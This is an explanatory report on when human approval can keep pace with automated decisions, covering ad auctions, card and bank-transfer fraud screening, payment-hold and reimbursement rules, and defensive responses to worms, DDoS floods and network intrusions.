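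As at Knight Capital, software repeated one mistake very quickly, but here most of the money was owed to publishers that had done nothing wrong and worried they would never receive it. Google promised to pay, so it bore the direct cost. It also said the error had not affected other advertisers, which is hard to accept because another buyer could have won each auction that the yellow ad won. Those advertisers missed some views, though they presumably did not pay for them.

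Each bid was high but not absurd. Google's current cap would not stop the same mistake today, because a $25 bid is one two-hundredth of that cap. A limit on total spending would protect better. At the average rate implied by AdExchanger's lower figure, the order spent about $590 a second and would have reached a $100 training limit in under a fifth of a second. Some bids already on their way to exchanges might still have won, but the loss would have been tiny.

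There was also no hurry to start the campaign. A second person could have spent several minutes reviewing the order with almost no downside, because the deadline applied only to the bids that followed. The trainees did not need a live market to practise in. OpenRTB already included a test mode in which exchanges could run auctions without billing anyone, although its designers may have intended it for checking software, not teaching staff. Google said it would investigate the failure and add safeguards.

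### Fraud and harmful placements

Ad fraud is harder to stop with a spending limit, because each purchase can look normal. For example, a dishonest publisher might use software to imitate readers and charge advertisers for ads that no person sees.

Suppose one view in a thousand on an honest site leads to a click, and a fraudulent site gets no clicks. The advertiser learns almost nothing from a single view without a click. After 1,000 views, an honest site still has a 37% chance of having had no clicks. After 10,000 views the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the advertiser has good reason to investigate. At $2 per thousand views, the advertiser has spent $20 by then. A careful fraudster can also fake clicks, so real detection systems need more than one signal.

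A person can usefully take part at this stage because an investigation covers a whole site. PubMatic says in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 that it selects publishers carefully and combines detection software with manual review and investigations. It also credits buyers for any fraudulent space they bought on its platform. Exchanges like PubMatic typically take a percentage of each sale, so without refunds they would earn money from fraud. Refunds give them a financial reason to look for fraud, but they cover only detected fraud. A small refund total could mean that fraud is rare or that the checks are poor.

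Refunds can also hurt honest publishers. AdExchanger reported in 2018 that Google reclaimed money each month for invalid traffic without telling sellers which views were fraudulent. If the software had wrongly classed real readers as fake, a publisher would have struggled to prove it. Each such error costs little, but together they can add up to a large sum for a small website.

A refund does not undo a harmful placement. An advertiser that pays 0.2 cents for a view could suffer far more damage if the ad appears beside violent material and someone shares a screenshot. Suppose one placement in 100,000 is harmful and a reviewer would catch 80% of them. Checking every view for ten seconds would pay for itself only if each harmful placement cost the advertiser at least about $7,000. The worst placements could cost a famous brand that much.

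Checking sites is much cheaper than checking views. Suppose a campaign buys 100 million views for $200,000. Having a person check each view for ten seconds would cost about $5.6 million in wages, while reviewing 5,000 sites for ten minutes each would cost less than $17,000. If the campaign bought only from sites that passed, it would miss other good sites, and an approved news site could still publish a report about a plane crash. An advertiser can reduce that risk by having software check the topic of each page, but it cannot have a person judge every combination of ad and page.

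### AI agents in ad buying

Since late 2025, advertising companies have been developing standards for AI agents, software that can carry out tasks with some independence. Most of the work these companies describe happens before an auction starts. PubMatic says its agents help find suitable ad space, prepare campaigns and launch them. The company is also contributing to AdCP, a standard for ad transactions between agents. The Current, an advertising news site, reported in November 2025 that the data company LiveRamp had donated the User Context Protocol to IAB Tech Lab. This related standard defines how agents exchange information about identity and context.

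The Agentic RTB Framework puts software agents inside the auction. IAB Tech Lab released a first version for public comment on 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens Agentic RTB Framework for container-based advertising*. IAB Tech Lab published code for implementing the standard, *Agentic RTB Framework* (2026), the following February.

Without the framework, an exchange that wants another company to check a bid request for fraud has to send the request over the internet and wait for an answer. Under the framework, the other company supplies its software in a container, a self-contained package that runs in the exchange's data centre. According to PPC Land, the container has no outside connection. It receives part of the bid request and proposes changes, and the exchange's system decides which to apply. A fraud checker might propose dropping a request that seems to come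 from a fake reader.

The main purpose of IAB Tech Lab's framework for agentic media buying is to save time. Anthony Katsur, the lab's chief executive, said in MediaPost's *Tech Lab Unveils Framework For Agentic Media Buying* that it could cut round trips of 600 to 800 milliseconds by as much as 80%, to between 120 and 160 milliseconds. Software can do a great deal of extra calculation in the time saved, but a person still could not review a bid.

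At least one company already runs its bidding models in an exchange's data centre. In April 2026, AdTech Today's *Bedrock Debuts Containerized DSP Deployment on Index Cloud* described how Bedrock, a company that buys ads for clients, had moved its bidder into Index Exchange's system. Several independent ad agencies were testing it with their own models. Ad buyers were using AI before this move. The Trade Desk introduced its Koa AI system in 2018, and its current platform uses AI to value views and predict winning prices. A container can hold a much simpler program than a chatbot-style language model, so the word "agent" in the framework's name does not mean that such a model chooses each bid.

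Campaign planning has no such deadline, so a person can still approve what an agent proposes. Suppose an agent prepares a $50,000 campaign with a 2% chance of an error that wastes the whole budget. A reviewer who catches half of such errors prevents an average loss of $500, and 15 minutes of their time at $60 an hour costs $15. If agents make planning so cheap that the advertiser splits the same budget into 1,000 campaigns of $50, review prevents an average loss of only 50 cents per campaign and still costs $15. The advertiser would then do better to have someone approve the overall plan and let software enforce a limit on total spending.

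## Blocking fraudulent card payments and bank transfers

When someone taps a card in a shop, the bank that issued it has a few seconds to approve or decline the payment. Like a bidder for ad space, the bank faces a hard deadline, but a mistake can cost hundreds of dollars instead of a fraction of a cent. It can therefore make sense to pay a person to check a doubtful payment, if there is time before the money or the goods are gone.

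### From the card terminal to the bank and back

A card payment usually involves two banks, the shop's (the acquirer) and the customer's (the issuer). The terminal sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, which forwards them to the issuer through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the customer has enough money or credit and that the payment does not look fraudulent. It sends its answer back by the same route, and the whole process takes seconds, according to Visa (2026).

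In its rules for member banks, Visa (2024) gives issuers 10 seconds to answer a request from a shop, or 5 seconds in Europe. American issuers must also keep their monthly average response time to 5 seconds or less.

The fraud score takes up little of this time. Mastercard's *Risk decisioning* says its software produces a score in 125 milliseconds, an eightieth of a 10-second limit. When Mastercard launched the product, Payment Expert (2024) reported a time of less than 50 milliseconds. Both figures come from the company and may cover different parts of the process. Visa's equivalent uses more than 500 attributes of each payment and two years of the account's history, according to its sales material (Visa, 2024).

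The software therefore leaves several seconds unused, and an issuer gains almost nothing by answering before other issuers do. But a person could not use those seconds well, because a reviewer would have to be free at that moment, open the record, read it and decide, and sending messages would also take some of the time. Visa's material refers to 160 billion transactions a year, or about 5,000 a second. Spending ten seconds on each would keep about 50,000 reviewers busy at any moment.

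If an issuer misses the deadline, Visa answers on its behalf, which the industry calls stand-in processing. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* says this takes milliseconds and follows parameters the issuer set in advance. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) describe a similar service and make the issuer liable for every payment the service approves. Issuers have to use it, and they cannot set its limits below Mastercard's defaults. If a bank insisted on human approval, the network's software would therefore decide for it, and the bank would pay for the software's mistakes.

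### Where to set the cut-off

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss from approving a fraudulent payment and M the cost of refusing an honest customer, who may abandon the purchase or switch to another card. Approving the payment costs p·L on average, and declining it costs (1 − p)·M. Declining is cheaper when

**p·L > (1 − p)·M**

or, rearranged, when p is above M/(L + M). If L is $100 and M is $10, the cut-off is 10/110, or 9.1%. Ten out of eleven payments at exactly that level of risk are honest, but it is still reasonable to refuse them all, because one fraud costs as much as ten offended customers.

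The cut-off depends on whose costs the bank counts. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs the bank only $1 in lost fees, while the shop and the customer bear the other $9. The bank would then decline any payment with a fraud risk above 1%. If it counted everyone's costs, it would also approve the many payments with risks between 1% and 9.1%.

Now suppose a reviewer who never makes a mistake can check a payment for $3. The table shows the average cost of each choice.

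| Chance of fraud | Approve | Decline | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00 | $9.90 | $3.00 |
| 5% | $5.00 | $9.50 | $3.00 |
| 9.1% | $9.09 | $9.09 | $3.00 |
| 30% | $30.00 | $7.00 | $3.00 |
| 80% | $80.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |

With a review cost of c, review is the cheapest choice when

**c/L < p < 1 − c/M**

which in this example means between 3% and 70%. Below 3%, fraud is too rare to justify the reviewer's fee. Above 70%, so few of the customers are honest that it costs less to refuse them all. If a review cost more than $9.09, it would never be the cheapest choice.

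Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range of fraud probabilities where review is the cheapest choice. If a reviewer catches 80% of frauds and wrongly refuses 5% of honest customers, that range is about 4.3% to 22%.

### Reviewing an order before it ships

A shop assistant cannot ask a customer to wait an hour at the till while someone investigates. Once the bank approves the payment, the customer leaves with the goods. An online merchant that ships the next day also receives the bank's approval within seconds, but it keeps the parcel until then. It can use the whole review band because a few hours of checking barely delay delivery.

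The card networks' rules allow time for this review. Under Mastercard's rules, a merchant normally has seven days after a final approval to submit the payment for processing, or 30 days if it asked for a preauthorisation, which suits purchases that might not go ahead. If a reviewer rejects the order, the merchant cancels it and must send a reversal within 24 hours. Once the customer's bank matches the reversal to the original payment, it has an hour to release the money it had set aside.

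Merchants partly choose how much time they have to check an order for fraud. A shop that promises delivery within two hours has less time than one that promises it within a week, and a shop that sells downloads has almost none unless it makes buyers wait.

Merchants surveyed for Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) reported reviewing an average of 21% of online orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024. The share they screened with software rose from 51% to 54%. The latest survey covered 1,278 people in 37 countries who manage payments or fraud.

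Merchants declined 18% of the orders they reviewed by hand. If those decisions were all correct, the average reviewed order had an 18% chance of being fraudulent, well inside the band in the example. Refusing such an order without review would cost $8.20 on average, compared with $3 for reviewing it.

Merchants seem to be cutting back on manual review because of its cost, since nothing in the survey suggests that they have less time. The share of merchants who named lower operating costs as their main priority in fraud management rose from 10% in 2024 to 29%. About half expected to spend the same or less on fraud staff over the next two years. This volume pressure can remove human review even when an order would not ship until the next day.

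The trend is less certain than it appears from the exact percentages. The latest survey included more merchants from Europe and Latin America than earlier ones, which could account for some of the change. Two Visa businesses also co-sponsored the survey, and Visa sells fraud-screening software.

### How many honest customers are refused?

About two-thirds of the merchants estimated their false positive rate at between 2% and 10%, mostly towards the lower end. They also estimated that 3.5% of orders were fraudulent. If both rates refer to all orders, a merchant with 10,000 orders would receive 350 fraudulent ones and refuse between 200 and 1,000 honest ones. Many merchants may therefore refuse more honest orders than they receive fraudulent ones.

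These figures are estimates, and merchants have no easy way to check them. A merchant usually learns that it approved a fraudulent order when the cardholder complains, but a customer whose honest order is refused often shops elsewhere. To measure its false positives, a merchant could approve a random sample of the orders its software would have refused, then wait to see which ones led to complaints. If the sample had 200 orders, half of them fraudulent, and each fraud cost $100, the test would cost $10,000.

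False positive rates also vary widely between companies. Among members of the Merchant Risk Council, the industry group that ran the survey with Visa, 41% reported rates below 2%. Among large companies outside the group, 44% reported rates above 5%. The members may have better software, or they may measure the rate differently.

Software companies tend to advertise how much more fraud they catch. Mastercard says its product improves detection by 20% on average, and Payment Expert reported that early modelling showed gains of 20% to 300%. Neither figure includes the number of legitimate payments blocked. A bank can always catch more fraud by lowering its cut-off for blocking payments, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

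### Ten seconds to send a bank transfer

Cardholders can dispute a card payment, and the card networks have rules for returning the money. A bank transfer is harder to undo. A fraudster can move the money through several other accounts within minutes, so the whole amount is often lost.

The European Union has nevertheless made transfers faster. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires an instant transfer in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. If the sender's bank has no confirmation by then, it must immediately return the money to the sender's account. Banks in the euro area had to be able to receive instant transfers from 9 January 2025 and to send them from 9 October 2025. The dates for banks in other EU countries are 9 January and 9 July 2027.

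Lawmakers set this deadline, and it applies regardless of what competing banks do. They wanted instant transfers to become common, and at least a third of payment companies did not offer them. Banks also cannot charge more for an instant transfer than for an ordinary one, so they cannot use price to steer customers towards slower transfers, which leave more time for checks.

According to the regulation's preamble, banks used to compare the names on each transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. Their software flagged a very large number of transfers, most of which staff found to be harmless. The deadline for instant transfers left staff no time to check, so banks rejected the flagged payments, including harmless ones.

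The EU now requires banks to check their customers against the asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and whenever a new freeze takes effect, instead of at each instant transfer. A person can then look into a possible match without delaying a payment. This is similar to reviewing an advert before it enters an auction, and it works because a customer's identity changes much less often than their payments.

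It doesn't work as well for fraud, because an honest customer can start dealing with a fraudster at any moment. The regulation therefore relies partly on the customer to prevent fraud. The Sofia Globe's *EC* (2025) reported that since 9 October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to check the recipient's name against the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. If the name doesn't match, the bank warns the customer that the money may go to someone else. If it almost matches, the bank shows the account holder's name.

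The ten seconds start only when the bank receives the order, so a customer can spend an hour thinking about the warning. The warning should make a mistyped account number easy to catch. A scam is harder to catch, because the fraudster may have told the customer to expect a warning, or may use an account in a name the customer trusts. People can also get used to closing these warnings, as Citigroup's traders did.

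Customers can also ask for a limit on instant transfers, either per payment or per day. A customer who never sends more than €500 could set the limit there, and the bank would have to refuse a larger transfer until the customer raised it. If a thief gets into the account, the limit protects the customer only if the thief cannot change it.

### Rules that slow suspicious payments

Britain, by contrast, has given banks more time to deal with suspicious transfers. Most British transfers arrive almost at once, but the law normally gives banks until the end of the next business day. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes a power, in force since 30 October 2024, to hold a suspicious payment past that deadline. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, says the extra time can be up to 72 hours.

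A bank can use the power only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer, and needs time to contact the customer or someone else relevant. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. For a payment ordered on a Monday, the bank would need its grounds by the end of Tuesday and could hold the money until the end of Friday. It cannot hold the payment for longer than necessary.

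In seventy-two hours, about 26,000 times as long as ten seconds, a bank employee can phone the customer, ask how they met the person they are paying, and give them time to talk to a relative. This kind of review can expose a scam because the evidence may be in the customer's story and not in the payment record.

Other countries use narrower triggers. Since June 2025, Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has required banks to watch for the rapid emptying of accounts that held at least S$50,000. If more than half the balance leaves within 24 hours, the bank must either block the payment until the customer confirms it or notify the customer and hold the payment for at least 24 hours. Banks must also impose a 12-hour cooling-off period on high-risk activities after a customer activates a new digital security token, the tool that approves transactions.

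Singapore also has a law to protect customers who insist on paying a fraudster. The Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict a suspected victim's account for up to 30 days, with extensions. The customer can still ask for money for legitimate needs such as living expenses. A police officer makes the decision rather than the bank's software. That decision can take much longer than a transfer and still protect the money left in the account.

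According to press reports in November 2023, Indian officials were considering a four-hour delay on the first digital payment between two people if it exceeded 2,000 rupees, about $24. Such a low threshold would delay many honest payments to shops, landlords and friends.

In November 2023, Australian banks promised more warnings and payment delays in an industry agreement, the Scam-Safe Accord. Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025, which gives companies duties to prevent and disrupt scams and sets large fines for those that fail. The Act sets no standard waiting period, so a bank can hold a risky payment for a day and send an ordinary one at once.

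The best way to measure the effect of a hold would be to compare similar payments with and without one. Britain's main evaluation doesn't do this because it covers a different policy that began in the same month.

### Who pays for a scam

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses for up to £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The government had planned to introduce the power to delay payments at the same time, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2024).

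Liability changes how long a bank is willing to wait. Let L be the size of the transfer, s the share of the loss that the bank bears, h the chance that a hold prevents the scam, c the cost of investigating and D the bank's cost from annoying an honest customer. If p is now the chance of a scam, the bank gains from holding the payment when

**p·h·s·L > c + (1 − p)·D**

Suppose the transfer is £5,000, a hold prevents 60% of scams, an investigation costs £15 and an annoyed customer costs the bank £10.

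| Share of the loss the bank bears | Bank holds the payment if the chance of a scam exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 10% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.8% |

A bank that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to delay a £5,000 payment, even if it is nearly certain that its customer will lose the money. If it bore half the loss, as under the British rule, it would investigate even if only 2 in 100 such payments were fraudulent.

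Liability can also make a bank too cautious. Suppose a delay costs an honest customer another £100, perhaps because a seller gives the car to someone else. A hold is then worthwhile only if the scam risk is above about 4%, counting everyone's costs and losses. A bank that bears half of the scam losses and none of the £100 would also hold payments with risks between 1.7% and 4%. Under the British delay power, banks owe customers any interest or charges that a hold causes, such as a late fee (Linklaters, *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected*, 2024), but they may not have to compensate a customer for losing the car.

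The reimbursement rule seems to have reduced fraud. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses through Faster Payments, Britain's main instant transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scams fell by about 35,000, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), and the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most. The review found no significant sign that customers had become careless because they expected a refund.

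The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned this evaluation of its own rule, so it had an interest in a good result. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objected that the figures miss scams that take a long time to discover. Romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before realising they are being scammed, and many cases from the first year may not have been reported yet. The measured fall could shrink as more claims are made.

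The evaluation also cannot show how much the holds themselves reduced fraud. It studied reimbursement and the publication of each bank's fraud figures, and Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* appears to exclude the power to delay payments. Banks may have reduced fraud by holding payments, buying better software or closing fraudsters' accounts. The evidence for making banks liable is stronger than the evidence for any particular waiting period.

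Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) reports that stronger controls appear to have made some payments more difficult, but finds limited evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it may not reflect the harm to the few customers whose urgent payments banks wrongly stopped, because a small number of large losses may barely change an average.

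Reimbursement also returns some of the money lost when the software and reviewers both miss a scam. From October 2024 to March 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covers (Payment Systems Regulator [PSR], 2026). Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days. But about 137,000 of the 438,300 claims fell outside the rule. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reported that the PSR planned a formal consultation for December 2026, partly because victims' outcomes remain inconsistent.

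### A right to human review afterwards

People sometimes have a legal right to human review after software makes a decision about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

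The GDPR's preamble mentions that the law may authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring. A card refusal that stops someone buying a coffee is unlikely to count as significant in any case. Freezing an account that holds someone's wages probably would, since the person might be unable to pay rent or buy food.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with looser rules. Firms can make significant automated decisions for a wider range of reasons, though tighter restrictions remain for sensitive information such as health records. Firms must still tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The human reviewer must play a meaningful part, so an employee who only confirms the software's decision would not be enough.

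Neither law requires a bank to wait for a person's approval before it blocks a payment. That is sensible when the bank suspects fraud, because it can release a held payment later but may never recover one it has sent. Software can stop the payment at once, and a person can then decide whether to release it.

The review helps more the sooner it happens. Suppose a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account on Monday, and £900 in rent is due on Wednesday. If a person corrects the mistake on Tuesday, the customer loses very little. If nobody corrects it until Friday, the bank can repay a £40 late fee but cannot undo the missed payment. Even a one-day delay could put a house purchase at risk.

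Wrongly refusing a small card payment does less harm. Visa's rules let a merchant retry a payment up to 15 times in 30 days after a bank declines it for suspected fraud, so a customer who confirms by text message that the payment was genuine may still get the goods. The customer may also have another card. Reviewing the refusal a week later can correct the customer's record and stop the same error from recurring, though it is too late to help with that purchase.

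The GDPR generally gives firms a month to respond to a request, and two more in complicated cases. A bank could therefore meet the deadline and still leave the customer in the example without access to their money when the next month's rent was due. A right to have a frozen account reviewed would be useful only if the deadline were set in hours and the bank had staff available to meet it.

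## Stopping cyberattacks in progress

Companies protect their computer networks much as banks handle suspicious payments. Software blocks something first, and a person decides later whether to release it. But in a cyberattack, the time available for human approval depends on the attacker. It varies much more than it does for a card payment, because some attacks end within a minute and others go on for months.

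### The Slammer worm of 2003

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software shortly before 5:30 a.m. Greenwich time on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

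At that rate, the worm would have needed 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes, to spread from one machine to the roughly 75,000 infections that researchers counted. A manager who took five minutes to approve a response would have allowed time for about 35 doublings, enough for 34 billion infections, but the worm ran short of targets long before then. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were using up the network capacity they needed to spread.

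People responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were filtering out the worm's messages. The filters freed up network capacity but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Airlines had to cancel flights, and some cash machines stopped working.

Filtering Slammer was unusually safe because the worm used a port, a numbered channel for network traffic, that few important services needed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* warns that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web pages, the filters could have done more harm than the worm. An automatic filter could have acted in time, but on a busier port its false positives might have been the larger problem.

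Microsoft had also released a patch, a correction to the faulty software, about six months earlier, so the owners of the infected machines had much longer to install it than the minutes they had to contain the worm.

### How fast a response has to be

A standard equation for epidemics describes how a worm spreads. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that have the worm, and β the rate at which an infected machine reaches other vulnerable machines. Then

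**di/dt = β·i·(1 − i)**

Growth speeds up as i rises, because more machines are spreading the worm, and slows down as 1 − i shrinks, because fewer targets are left. At first, the number of infections doubles every (ln 2)/β seconds.

For a worm that picks internet addresses at random, β is r·N/2³², where r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² is the number of possible addresses. In the early phase, each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average, and at least 75,000 machines were vulnerable. That gives a β of about 0.07 per second and a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds.

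*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues) used this model to simulate two defences against Code Red, a slower worm that infected about 360,000 machines in 2001. Blacklisting blocks all messages from machines known to have the worm, so each newly infected machine needs its own entry. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, so one description of that code stops every copy. In the simulations, blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes, and content filtering within two hours, to keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours with 95% confidence.

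The 20-minute figure follows from the equation. Early in an outbreak, an infected machine that stays connected for a time R passes the worm to about β·R others. The worm dies out if that number is below one, so the defence has to act within

**R < 1/β**

Early in an outbreak, a computer infected with the Code Red worm and making ten attempts a second takes an average of about 20 minutes to infect another (1/β, where β is the infection rate). For the Slammer worm, the average is about 14 seconds, barely enough time for a person to read an alert.

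Content filtering allows more time, but to stop a worm that makes 1,000 infection attempts a second, defenders would still have to notice it, write a filter and install it on every network within about two minutes. Slammer was nearly that aggressive, after adjusting for its smaller number of targets.

A fast response also needs wide coverage. When only the 100 largest internet providers took part in the simulated defence, a worm making 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however fast the response was. Those providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but the worm kept spreading along the rest. Persuading more providers to take part would then help more than responding a second sooner.

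### Floods of traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a website or network with so much traffic that genuine users cannot get through. The largest attacks are now very short. One in November 2025 peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds (The Hacker News, 2026). NETSCOUT's *DDoS Threat Intelligence Report Issue 16* (2026) counted more than eight million DDoS attacks in the second half of 2025, the largest of which was about as big.

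Most floods are smaller, but they also end quickly. Cloudflare (2026), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, stopped 18.2 million network-level attacks from July to September 2026. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes and 98% stayed below one gigabit per second, a rate that can still overwhelm a server. Nokia found that 78% of attacks end within five minutes, up from 44% in 2024, according to ITPro's *Critical networks face unprecedented threat as DDoS attacks are getting shorter*. Vercara (2026), another protection company, recorded a median duration of 8.6 minutes in February.

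Cloudflare argues in its report on the first half of 2026 that people have "no practical window" to intervene. The company has an interest in this claim because it sells automatic protection, but the claim seems right for most flood attacks, because an analyst who takes five minutes to open and understand an alert has missed most of the attack.

There are also too many attacks for people to approve each response. Cloudflare stopped about 8,200 attacks an hour, so spending ten minutes on each would require nearly 1,400 analysts on duty at all times. Blocking a legitimate request by mistake usually does little harm, since the visitor can reload the page.

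The remaining 4% of attacks still amounts to more than 700,000 in three months, and one lasted 49.7 hours. Software has to stop the first wave, but in a long attack people can adjust the filters, help customers and trace the source. People also fix the faults that attacks cause, which can take hours or days even when the flood lasts only seconds.

No exchange or regulator can impose a slower pace on attackers. Police can shut down their equipment, and Cloudflare suggests that police action against four attack networks may explain why attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third. But police dismantled those networks early in the year, and the number of these attacks still rose sixfold in the second quarter, so the connection is uncertain.

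### Intruders inside a network

An intruder who wants to steal data or demand a ransom usually gets into one machine or account first, then looks for a way to reach others. CrowdStrike, an American security company, calls the time between first access and the move to another system breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and that the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes, according to CrowdStrike's announcement of the figures.

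CrowdStrike, which sells protection against these intruders, did not say how many intrusions its average covers. The average leaves out government spies, who often move slowly to avoid notice. Individual intrusions may also vary widely around it, and the 27-second case is a single intrusion. CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* quotes a CrowdStrike executive telling reporters that defenders face a "potential breach every 30 seconds". This confuses how fast one intruder moved with how often intruders arrive.

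The best comparisons also come from companies that sell security services, though the British company Sophos publishes its raw data. Its report *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median intruder took 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can use what on many company networks. Data theft came about 79 hours after the start of an attack. These figures are consistent with CrowdStrike's, because an intruder can reach a second laptop in half an hour and take much longer to reach the central directory.

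Some criminals break in and then pass their access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, puts the median time before this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The main reason is that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Only 9% of Mandiant's investigations involved such a hand-off, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

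Whether a firm can afford human approval also depends on how soon it notices the intruder. Let b be the breakout time, d the time until detection, a the time an approver takes and e the time needed to cut off the machine. The firm confines the intruder to the first machine if

**d + a + e < b**

If an intruder takes 29 minutes to spread from the first machine to another, and the firm needs five minutes to detect the intrusion and one to cut off the machine, the approver has 23 minutes to decide. If the intruder takes 27 seconds, the attack spreads before the firm detects it. In the Sophos cases, intruders typically went unnoticed for three days, and Mandiant's median was 14 days. Five minutes of approval adds only about 0.1% to a three-day delay. As detection gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the response time, so firms with good detection software have the most to gain from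 automatic containment.

The approver also has to be available when an attack comes. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and in the Sophos cases criminals launched 88% of it outside local business hours. A firm that allows 23 minutes for approval therefore needs someone on duty all night, which a small company may not be able to afford.

### Flaws and patches

Defenders also face a deadline when a software flaw is published, often before any intruder has arrived, because attackers can study the announcement and look for unpatched machines. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that, among attacks between January and June that exploited flaws with published working sample code, 88% took place within 48 hours of the code's release. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that groups linked to China sometimes needed less than 24 hours.

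The 88% is a share of attacks, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit 88% of flaws within two days. But a company that approves patches at a weekly meeting would miss most of the period when these attacks happened.

Some attackers exploit a vulnerability before it is announced. Mandiant estimated that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before a patch was available. Approving patches faster cannot stop attacks that happen before a patch exists.

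Sophos, by contrast, reports a median of 322 days from the patch or first warning to the attack, across 52 cases in which it could identify the flaw. A single flaw in SonicWall's network equipment accounted for about two-thirds of those cases, so the median largely reflects one product. The figure still shows that many organisations remain exposed long after they could have acted. During the Code Red outbreak in 2001, most owners took 16 days to fix their machines.

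A firm can sometimes gain time by taking a vulnerable service off the internet while it tests a patch. This interrupts the service, but staff can reconnect it later. Installing a patch on every machine immediately is risky because a faulty update can disable the computers it should protect.

### How automatic containment works

Suppose an accountant's laptop starts altering hundreds of shared files at 2:10 a.m. Monitoring software on the laptop sends a central system a record of which programs are running, which files they change and which other machines they contact.

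The central system then estimates how likely the activity is to be an attack. This confidence score works like the fraud score for a card payment. Changing many files might raise it only a little, because backup programs also do this. It rises much more if the accountant has never worked at night and the program is new to the company.

If the score passes a threshold, the software isolates the laptop by blocking all its connections except the one to the security system, so staff can still examine it remotely. The software may also suspend the accountant's account, which ends current sessions and prevents new ones. If the score is below the threshold, the software can request an analyst's approval before acting.

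Isolating the laptop may not be enough if someone has stolen the accountant's password and is using another computer. Stolen or abused logins were behind about two-thirds of the Sophos cases. CrowdStrike describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, without needing to move between machines. Breakout time doesn't measure an attack like this, and isolating a laptop would not stop it.

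An analyst then reads the record and phones the accountant. If the file changes came from a new backup program, the analyst reconnects the laptop and sets the software to recognise the program in future. If the laptop has been sending data to a stranger, it stays isolated until staff have cleaned it. The analyst can take an hour to decide, because the laptop can't do further damage while it is isolated.

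### A laptop, a factory and a hospital

This arrangement depends on being able to reverse the action cheaply. The table gives sensible defaults for several defensive actions.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Time needed to undo it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | One employee stops work | Minutes | Automatic |
| Suspend one account | One person loses email and files | Minutes | Automatic |
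| Block a source of web traffic | Some genuine visitors cannot connect | Minutes | Automatic, with an expiry time |
| Erase a machine | Work and evidence may disappear | Perhaps never possible | Approval |
| Stop a production line | Lost output, possibly damaged goods | Hours or days | Approval |
| Shut down hospital records | Staff treat patients without them | Hours, but injuries may be permanent | Approval |

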